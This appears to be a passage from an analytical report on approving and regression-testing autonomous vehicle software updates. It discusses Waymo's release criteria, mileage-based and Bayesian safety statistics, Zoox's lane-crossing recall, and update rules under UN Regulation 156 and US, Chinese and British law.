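Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo, their employer, approves a version. They leave out the engineering checks during development and start with the review of a finished candidate. Waymo judges it by twelve criteria:

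| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and the possible harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the software passes the tests for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference driver |
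| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of scenarios, and how often the car breaks important rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
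| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether engineers resolve known risks on time |
| Field safety | New problems that appear in service |

To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real collisions with simulated outcomes of collisions and near misses, and checks for regressions against earlier releases. It also uses data from earlier versions that remain "behaviorally relevant". Waymo itself judges how far a new version may differ before the old data stop being relevant.

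Each method has an owner, who reports on the candidate version. A committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and the company's Safety Board decides whether to release the version. The board approves the targets before the evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result. No formula combines the twelve results. One failed indicator seldom blocks a release by itself, although single events have done so.

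Approval also comes with conditions. The board can leave denser fog out of the operational design domain, slow the rollout, or cap the miles the fleet may drive. It can also divide those miles between cities according to how well Waymo knows the driving conditions in each. If Waymo isn't yet confident about a version in heavy rain, the board might allow it fewer miles in a rainy city.

All this is Waymo's own account, and it gives no targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a release. A separate team, also within Waymo, writes the safety case, the documented argument that the process works.

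The company published the criteria in May 2025, three months before the release that introduced the school bus fault. If that release went through the same review, the review didn't prevent the fault. The criterion for traffic rules sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios, so a version could pass despite failing some scenarios in a group. It isn't known whether this release passed that way.

It is also unclear how much of the review a small update receives. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo conducts the review before entering new areas, adopting new platforms or making major software upgrades. Waymo began installing its school bus hotfix six days after deciding on it, so urgent repairs may get a shorter review.

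Other companies have disclosed parts of their process. According to Favarò and colleagues, Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, and Gatik has published a framework for assessing its own. Zoox's recall report shows that a Safety Committee reviews problems from the field and decides on recalls, but the report contains no criteria for approving a release.

### What practitioners say about their own testing

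Carmakers may have less capable tools than Waymo describes. *From Research to Practice* draws on workshops with 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker, and two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. The practitioners said that many of their scenarios were recordings they couldn't freely search or change. Their systems also didn't yet support large-scale simulation with arbitrary changes to the scenarios. The carmaker therefore couldn't yet run some of the searches and random variations that researchers propose. The practitioners already used methods similar to one that estimates the probability of rare failures in stages, and they thought that CoCoMagic, the search for differences between two versions, could support their regression testing.

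Four of the practitioners wrote down 12 open questions about testing, and a group of five rated each for importance and urgency from 1 to 5. The question of how to reuse safety evidence across retrained models and over-the-air updates scored 3.80. Two questions about end-to-end systems tied for the highest score, 4.40, and the question of how to validate simulators scored 4.20. The gap between 3.80 and 4.40 is only three points summed across the five raters, so the exact order means little.

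The survey by Liao and colleagues is broader but further from company practice. They sent 5,200 emails, received 206 responses, kept 90 and added ten from a pilot. Of these 100 respondents, 59% worked at research institutes, and 27 answered follow-up questions. Their main demands included more varied rare cases and a smaller gap between simulation and reality. The survey is better evidence of what the field finds lacking than of how companies approve software.

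### How many miles would be enough?

Driving on real roads without any deaths seems the most direct evidence that a car is safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, calculates how much of this driving a developer would need.

The reasoning is the same as in Simon Burton's calculation for collisions. With *F* for the probability of a death in one mile, the developer needs the distance *n* that a car with this death rate would have only a 5% chance of driving without one:

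(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*).

In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The numerator is about −3.00 and the denominator is practically −*F*, which gives

*n* = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet, at two million miles a week, would need more than two and a half years.

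The 95% confidence level means that a car with the same death rate as human drivers would fail the test about 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safe. Even a car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the developer needs about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

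Injuries and crashes are more common, so they require fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give these figures, all for 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

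The second row allows for events during the test and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It is more realistic for crashes, since any large fleet will have some. Waymo's fleet would need about 32 weeks to drive 65 million miles. The national average is a rough standard for a robotaxi, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and roads the robotaxi doesn't use. Waymo says it adjusts its human benchmark for such differences.

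### Why an update puts earlier miles in doubt

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, and an update can change that risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that road tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. A developer who accepts this has to start counting miles from zero after each update, as Burton also argued, and will never reach 275 million miles with one version.

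Counting all the miles driven by earlier versions is worse. Suppose earlier versions drove 270 million miles without a death and the new one adds 5 million. The total is then 275 million miles without a death, but even if the update had raised the death rate to ten times the average for human drivers, the new version would have a 58% chance of driving its 5 million miles without one.

Calculations that assume nothing has changed can still expose weak claims. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a safety engineering mailing list, recommends checking whether a claim would hold even under "invariance of everything". If there are too few test miles to support the claim under that generous assumption, there are certainly too few for software that keeps changing.

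Developers can also follow the trend across versions. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted trends to how often human drivers took over from Waymo's software during 51 months of road tests. A falling trend is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that the latest version continues it. *Safety Case Templates* therefore concludes that every version needs some road testing of its own.

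### Carrying part of the confidence over

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common habit of keeping all the earlier evidence or none of it, and proposes conservative Bayesian inference instead. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, then updates those probabilities with the results. Few people can justify such a complete set of probabilities. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method calculates the result for the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

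Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability belongs to a rate just above the human one, because that is the hardest to detect. The odds that the car is safe enough then start at 9 to 1, and after *n* miles without a death they are

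9 × *e*^(*n*(*p* − *ε*)),

where *p* is the human death rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and *ε* is a hundredth of that. For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles.

The number of miles needed therefore depends heavily on how confident the assessor is beforehand. By the same formula, an assessor who is about 50% sure needs roughly as many miles as in the RAND calculation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence could come from a separate safety system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. That would be harder to argue for Waymo's cars, because Waymo describes its onboard safety checks as AI-based too.

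An update adds another belief, namely how sure the assessor is that the new version B is no worse than the old version A. If the assessor was 90% sure that A met the goal, the least favourable case consists of three possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability if 99% sure that B is no worse | Probability if 80% sure | Miles that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions have a hundredth of the human death rate | 89% | 70% | Practically none |
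| Both are just worse than human drivers | 10% | 10% | A's and B's |
| A is nearly perfect, and B is just worse than human drivers | 1% | 20% | B's only |

A's miles are not evidence against the last possibility, because a nearly perfect A would also have driven them without a death. Suppose A has driven 69 million death-free miles. If the assessor is completely sure that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million death-free miles, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

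Once A has driven enough miles, its good record can count against B. Each further mile without a death makes it more likely that A is nearly perfect, which widens the range of death rates at which B would be worse than A. For an assessor who is 80% sure, the miles B must drive first fall as A drives further, then rise without limit.

The 170 million miles are also more than the 69 million that A needed from the start, because the assessor was 90% sure that A met the goal but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. If engineers can justify the same 90% confidence in B directly, starting again would take fewer miles.

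It is hard to be 99% sure that an update has not made the car worse. A paired comparison in simulation can support that belief, but only as far as the simulator is accurate and the scenarios include what could cause deaths. Even with that confidence, driving the 19 million miles would take Waymo's fleet more than nine weeks. If a developer is 99% sure of each of ten updates, it can be only about 90% sure that none of them made the car worse. By the same formula, the tenth update would then need about 117 million miles, assuming the versions in between had hardly driven.

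Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also found that old evidence replaced little new testing in their own example. They kept the software the same and changed the season from winter to summer, which reduced difficult conditions from 14% to 9% of scenarios. Assuming 90% confidence that summer driving was no riskier, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would have helped less and less, because it can't remove the remaining 10% doubt about whether summer is riskier. They leave software updates to future work.

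These methods also depend on accurate records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can intervene when the driving software proposes a dangerous manoeuvre. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two needless interventions and misses two necessary ones. If the log records only "four errors", even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Identifying the kind of error sometimes requires simulation. For example, when a car brakes and no crash follows, someone has to simulate what would have happened without braking.

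Salako and Muhammad also describe a more modest approach by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping. A developer has to show only that a version is likely to get through the next stretch of driving without a failure, not that it is safe for its whole life. For example, after three million miles without a serious injury, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles. If it then allows 100,000 more miles, it can expect at most 0.1 serious injuries. After 30 million miles without one, the same level of risk would allow a million more. Waymo's mileage caps also limit risk by limiting exposure. Confidence bootstrapping seems a better basis for a release than a mileage target no version can reach, but the decision to allow the first stretch after an update still depends on how much the developer trusts its tests.

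### Sixty-two lane crossings at Zoox

Monitoring after release finds frequent faults much faster than rare ones. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox searched its field data for similar events and had found 62 by 5 December, about four a week. In each, a car crossed a lane line at or near an intersection without needing to. None led to a collision, according to Zoox's report to NHTSA.

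The crossings occurred because the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, changed its route unexpectedly, or made poor attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November corrected some of these errors. Zoox developed and verified another update between 8 and 18 December, its Safety Committee decided on a recall on 16 December, and the company installed the update on 19 December. The recall covered 332 vehicles. The cars had stayed in service for nearly four months after the first event.

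Zoox doesn't say how many of the 62 crossings happened after the November update. At a constant rate, about 17 would have happened in the four weeks between 7 November and 5 December. If 10 or fewer happened in that time, the update probably helped, since chance alone would produce so few only about 3% of the time. These figures assume the fleet drove the same number of miles each week, which the report doesn't show.

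The different causes also need different regression tests. A simulation with a double-parked van won't show what the car does when its route changes in the middle of a turn. Correcting the attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic also needs care, because a change that makes the car less likely to move could leave it standing in the intersection.

The December update was much easier to check on the road than a claim about deaths. By the formula for driving without an event, five days without a crossing are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen below the average of the previous months. If the November update had already halved the rate, it would take ten days.

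## What does the law require before an update?

US law let Zoox decide for itself when its corrected software was ready. In Europe, a manufacturer may need a government authority's approval before releasing such an update. Under type approval, which the EU, Japan and many other countries use, an authority examines a representative vehicle and approves the whole type before the manufacturer may sell it. Under self-certification, the US system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the safety standards, and the government can act later if they don't. Lawmakers designed both systems for cars that hardly changed after they left the factory.

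| Where | Whose agreement does a developer need before it updates approved or permitted cars? |
|---|---|
| Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including the EU | An approval authority's, if the update affects something the authority has approved |
| United States, federal law | Nobody's |
| California | The state's, if the cars are to drive in new places or conditions |
| China | The industry ministry's, to add or update automated driving functions |
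| Britain | The Automated Vehicles Act leaves this to later regulations |

### UN Regulation 156, step by step

The UN (2021) wrote Regulation 156 for every kind of vehicle software, and it came into force on 22 January 2021. Suppose a European carmaker has retrained its pedestrian detector and wants to send the new version to cars already on the road.

Before the carmaker could have the car approved under this regulation, it needed a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to plan, check, deliver and record updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes this as an audit in which the agency assesses the company's system and interviews its staff. The certificate lasts for up to three years, but the authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate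 if the company no longer complies. A carmaker that sends out an update every month could therefore release 36 versions between full assessments.

The authority also tests a vehicle, but only to verify that the carmaker has put its documented update measures into practice. The test might show that the car rejects a tampered file, but it doesn't measure how well the car drives.

For each update, the carmaker then works out which vehicles should receive it, whether it is compatible with their hardware and software, and which other systems depend on the changed one. It must assess whether the update affects any type-approved system, or adds or enables functions that the car didn't have when the authority approved it. It must also consider whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification".

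The carmaker makes this assessment itself. For a new brake controller, the answer is fairly clear, because the braking tests measured what the controller does. A retrained detector is harder to judge, because a complete list of the systems that depend on it may include nearly everything that moves the car. The carmaker has a reason to keep the list short, because it then doesn't have to take the update to the authority.

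If the update does affect an approval, the manufacturer may need an extension or a new approval. Regulation 156 has its own procedure for changes to the matters it covers. The manufacturer notifies the authority, which either accepts that the vehicle still complies or requires a further test report from a technical service, the body that carries out approval tests. The paragraph describing this procedure sets no deadline for the decision.

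An identification number called an RXSWIN helps authorities keep track of the approved software. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives the example of R79SWIN, for software that affects the steering approval. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port, but the carmaker has to change it only if new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two cars with the same number can therefore drive differently if the carmaker judged that the difference didn't affect the approval. An investigator would have to consult the carmaker's register, which must list the software versions before and after each update, with checksums or similar data to reveal alterations.

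The carmaker also has to document nine points about every update, including its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the carmaker sought approval, and confirmation that the update has "undergone and successfully passed verification and validation procedures". For over-the-air updates, the car must have enough power to finish the installation, and the owner must be able to find out beforehand what will change.

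These requirements imply regression testing without mentioning it, since nobody can tell whether old test results still cover a car without knowing how the update changed its driving. The carmaker must also satisfy the authority that its verification methods are "appropriate". But the regulation sets no minimum number of scenarios and doesn't require the carmaker to run the old and new versions side by side. A carmaker could truthfully confirm that its update passed even if none of its tests included a stopped school bus.

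After a failed or interrupted update, the car must be able to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state. This rule protects against a broken installation, but a version that installs correctly and then drives badly doesn't seem to count as a failed update.

The definition of an update is broader and includes changes to configuration parameters. It doesn't mention maps, so it is less clear whether moving a lane's centre by 10 centimetres would count.

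### Cars that someone has already bought

According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, Regulation 156 has applied in the EU since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose manufacturers send updates that affect approved characteristics to cars already registered. Since 7 July 2026, it has also applied to new complete vehicles of older types that receive such updates.

Type approval traditionally covers vehicles a factory is about to produce, so it doesn't suit registered cars well. The working papers that GlobalAutoRegs lists for 2025 and 2026 include a plan to address this. Officials want a way to show that a car complied at particular moments in its life, not only when it went on sale, and a numbering system for approvals that accounts for updates. A French proposal would let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in registered ones. It would amend more than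 a dozen regulations, including those on braking, steering and automated lane keeping.

Governments also disagree about who should supervise updates. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a company's update system and another had approved its vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. It proposed that the same authority do both. Britain replied in a paper that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities. The German concern applies to robotaxi updates, because the authority that knows how the car should drive might never have examined how the company tests changes.

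A revision of the regulation, the 01 series, would require an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses when it updates registered cars, except for systems it doesn't plan to update. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), the UN's vehicle forum sent the revision to a vote in November 2025. The accompanying non-binding guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), explains how a company can show that it complies.

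### The UN's rules for automated driving

Regulation 156 covers how a company manages updates, whatever the software does. The global rules for automated driving systems that the same forum adopted on 24 June 2026 cover the driving. They consist of two sets with the same requirements, because the countries belong to two different treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that gets a vehicle approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The US, China and Canada don't belong to that agreement and voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

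The version for the first group is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Reports differ on when it takes effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month, while a UN official told AFP, as carried by The Korea Herald, that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. Regulation 156 took about that long, from a vote in June 2020 to January 2021. As of October 2026, Regulation 185 had been adopted but was probably not yet in force. The version under the 1998 agreement binds a country only once that country writes it into its own law, although countries that vote for such a text commit to starting that process.

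Manufacturers will have to show that their ADS drives at least as well as a competent human driver and poses no unreasonable risk. According to WAM, they need audited safety management for the system's whole life, continuous monitoring on the road, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real traffic. Their simulators must meet "strict credibility criteria", so developers must show that a simulator's results can be trusted before relying on it.

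The rules depend less on fixed tests than older vehicle regulations do. According to the minutes of a March meeting in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also stresses that no single performance measure in the draft decides whether a car is safe enough.

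This approach suits software that changes every month, because a developer can adapt its evidence to each update instead of repeating a test unrelated to the change. It also lets the developer decide how much retesting is enough. None of these accounts mentions regression tests, though it is hard to see how a safety case could remain valid after an update without them. If the old case relied on the car waiting for school buses, someone has to check that the new version still does.

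It also isn't fully settled which authority a manufacturer must satisfy. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft gives the same powers to approval authorities in countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that the requirement concerned only the authority that grants the approval. A Swiss town might therefore depend on another country's authority to question an update that makes the cars drive worse on Swiss roads.

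Driver assistance falls outside these rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers it instead, and includes sections on validation, monitoring and software identification. An update that turns a supervised car into a robotaxi would move the car from the driver-assistance rules to these.

The EU regulated the approval of fully automated vehicles before the UN did, through Regulation 2022/1426. According to a recital in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, performance tests alone aren't enough for such complex systems. The manufacturer's documents must also demonstrate that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime. An annex sets out how to assess the credibility of simulation tools, including by comparing them with physical tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) extends the type-approval rules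 to automated valet parking in vehicles that manufacturers can build in unlimited numbers.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes the UN rules but calls them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework". That seems right for updates in particular, because much will depend on how authorities interpret the safety case when the software changes.

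### The United States: release first, recall later

US federal law requires no approval for a new car or for new software in an existing one. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. The standards contain no driving test for an ADS, so an update can change how a robotaxi responds to pedestrians without affecting anything the company has certified.

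The government's main power applies after an update is released. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy, even if no standard covers the defect. This rule is why Waymo had to recall cars it owned and had already repaired. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall.

Neither the Act nor the recall rules mention regression testing. They do give companies a reason to do it, because a recall is public and costly, and they let NHTSA demand the test records after something goes wrong. But if a company skips the tests and nothing goes wrong, it has broken no rule on testing.

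The federal changes of 2025 made it easier to put driverless vehicles on the road but didn't add a check on updates. In June, NHTSA simplified its exemptions for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals and extended the deadline for reporting serious ADS crashes from one day to five. In September, it announced plans to adapt several standards to vehicles without manual controls. The US vote for the UN's rules in June 2026 could eventually have a greater effect. US officials had said in January that they would publish the draft rules for public comment, but publishing them doesn't commit the US to their requirements. Requiring a safety case also wouldn't by itself introduce approval before release.

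States control who may operate on their roads. California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and another for deployment. A deployment permit covers a stated operational design domain, and the company needs the department's approval to enlarge it, as Waymo would to drive on more freeways. A new software version that drives on the same streets in the same weather doesn't need that approval, although it could change the driving far more than adding a few streets would.

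The department can suspend a permit, as it did in October 2023 with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Under a state law passed in 2024, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, starting in July 2026. Before this law, police had no driver to ticket. The notices add another source of evidence and may reveal a regression sooner, but only after cars have started breaking the rule. In April 2025, the department also proposed a wider revision of its regulations, including permits for heavy driverless trucks.

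### China and Britain

China comes closest to requiring approval for every driving update. In 2021, its industry ministry issued guidance barring companies from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules for connected cars generally. Companies must test an update and file it with the ministry before sending it out, and they may not use updates to conceal defects. If an update repairs a safety defect, recall law also applies. A mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and resembles Regulation 156.

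A further standard, GB 44721:2026, covers driving by vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published it on 30 July 2026. It takes effect for new types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later. 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, on the state news site China.org.cn, that the standard would introduce standardised test scenarios. China's representative at the UN had said the national rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

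Standardised scenarios make it easy to compare two versions, because both go through the same tests, and they let outsiders check the result. But if the scenarios are public and rarely change, developers can tune their software to them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 introduces an authorisation in addition to ordinary vehicle approval. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The authorisation requirements must be designed so that the vehicle continues to satisfy this test, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if it doesn't.

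The Act sets no procedure for individual updates and doesn't mention regression testing. But a company commits a criminal offence if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information in certain circumstances, so hiding a failed comparison between versions could become very risky. In June 2025, the government announced that the full system would begin in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

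### Does approval before release make updates safer?

The main objection to requiring approval for each update is that it also delays repairs. Tesla began sending out its fix for false braking two days after the faulty release. If an authority had needed four weeks to approve the fix, customers would have spent those weeks with an older version or without emergency braking.

Supporters of approval can point to Waymo's school bus fault, which remained in cars on the road for about nine weeks. During that time, children and other road users were effectively part of a test without being asked.

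A simple calculation shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose a faulty update stays on the road for *T* weeks before the developer finds and repairs it. An authority that reviews every update catches the fault beforehand with probability *q*, but its review also delays the repair of any fault it misses by *w* weeks. The average time on the road is then (1 − *q*)(*T* + *w*) instead of *T*, so review reduces exposure to the fault if

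*q* > *w* / (*T* + *w*).

If a review takes four weeks and *T* = 9 weeks, as for Waymo's fault, the authority has to catch at least 31% of such faults for the review to be worthwhile. If *T* = 2 days, as for Tesla's, it has to catch 93%. Review is therefore most useful against rare faults that take a long time to show up on the road, and hardly worth the delay for faults that customers notice by the next morning. If the authority reviews urgent repairs in two days, the threshold for a fault like Waymo's falls to about 3%.

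When a flaw was in the car from the start, reviewing the update that fixes it only delays the repair. In the meantime, a robotaxi company can restore an earlier version, keep its cars off certain roads or take them out of service, as long as the law lets it do so immediately. The delay is then expensive and inconvenient rather than dangerous. Owners of private cars are harder to protect this way, because they may need the car to get to work.

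The comparison also exaggerates how different the systems are. Under Regulation 156, an authority may never see an update that the manufacturer judges irrelevant to the approval, but the manufacturer can't legally release it without assessing it and keeping a record. US federal law could require the same without delaying repairs. Investigators would then know what a company had tested before a regression reached the road.

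Whether a full review is worth the delay depends mostly on *q*. An authority that only reads the developer's own test results may catch few faults that the developer missed. It would probably catch more by running scenarios the developer hasn't seen on both the old and the new version. An authority could measure its success by asking a developer to submit some versions with deliberate regressions among the real ones, and counting how many of the regressions its reviewers find.
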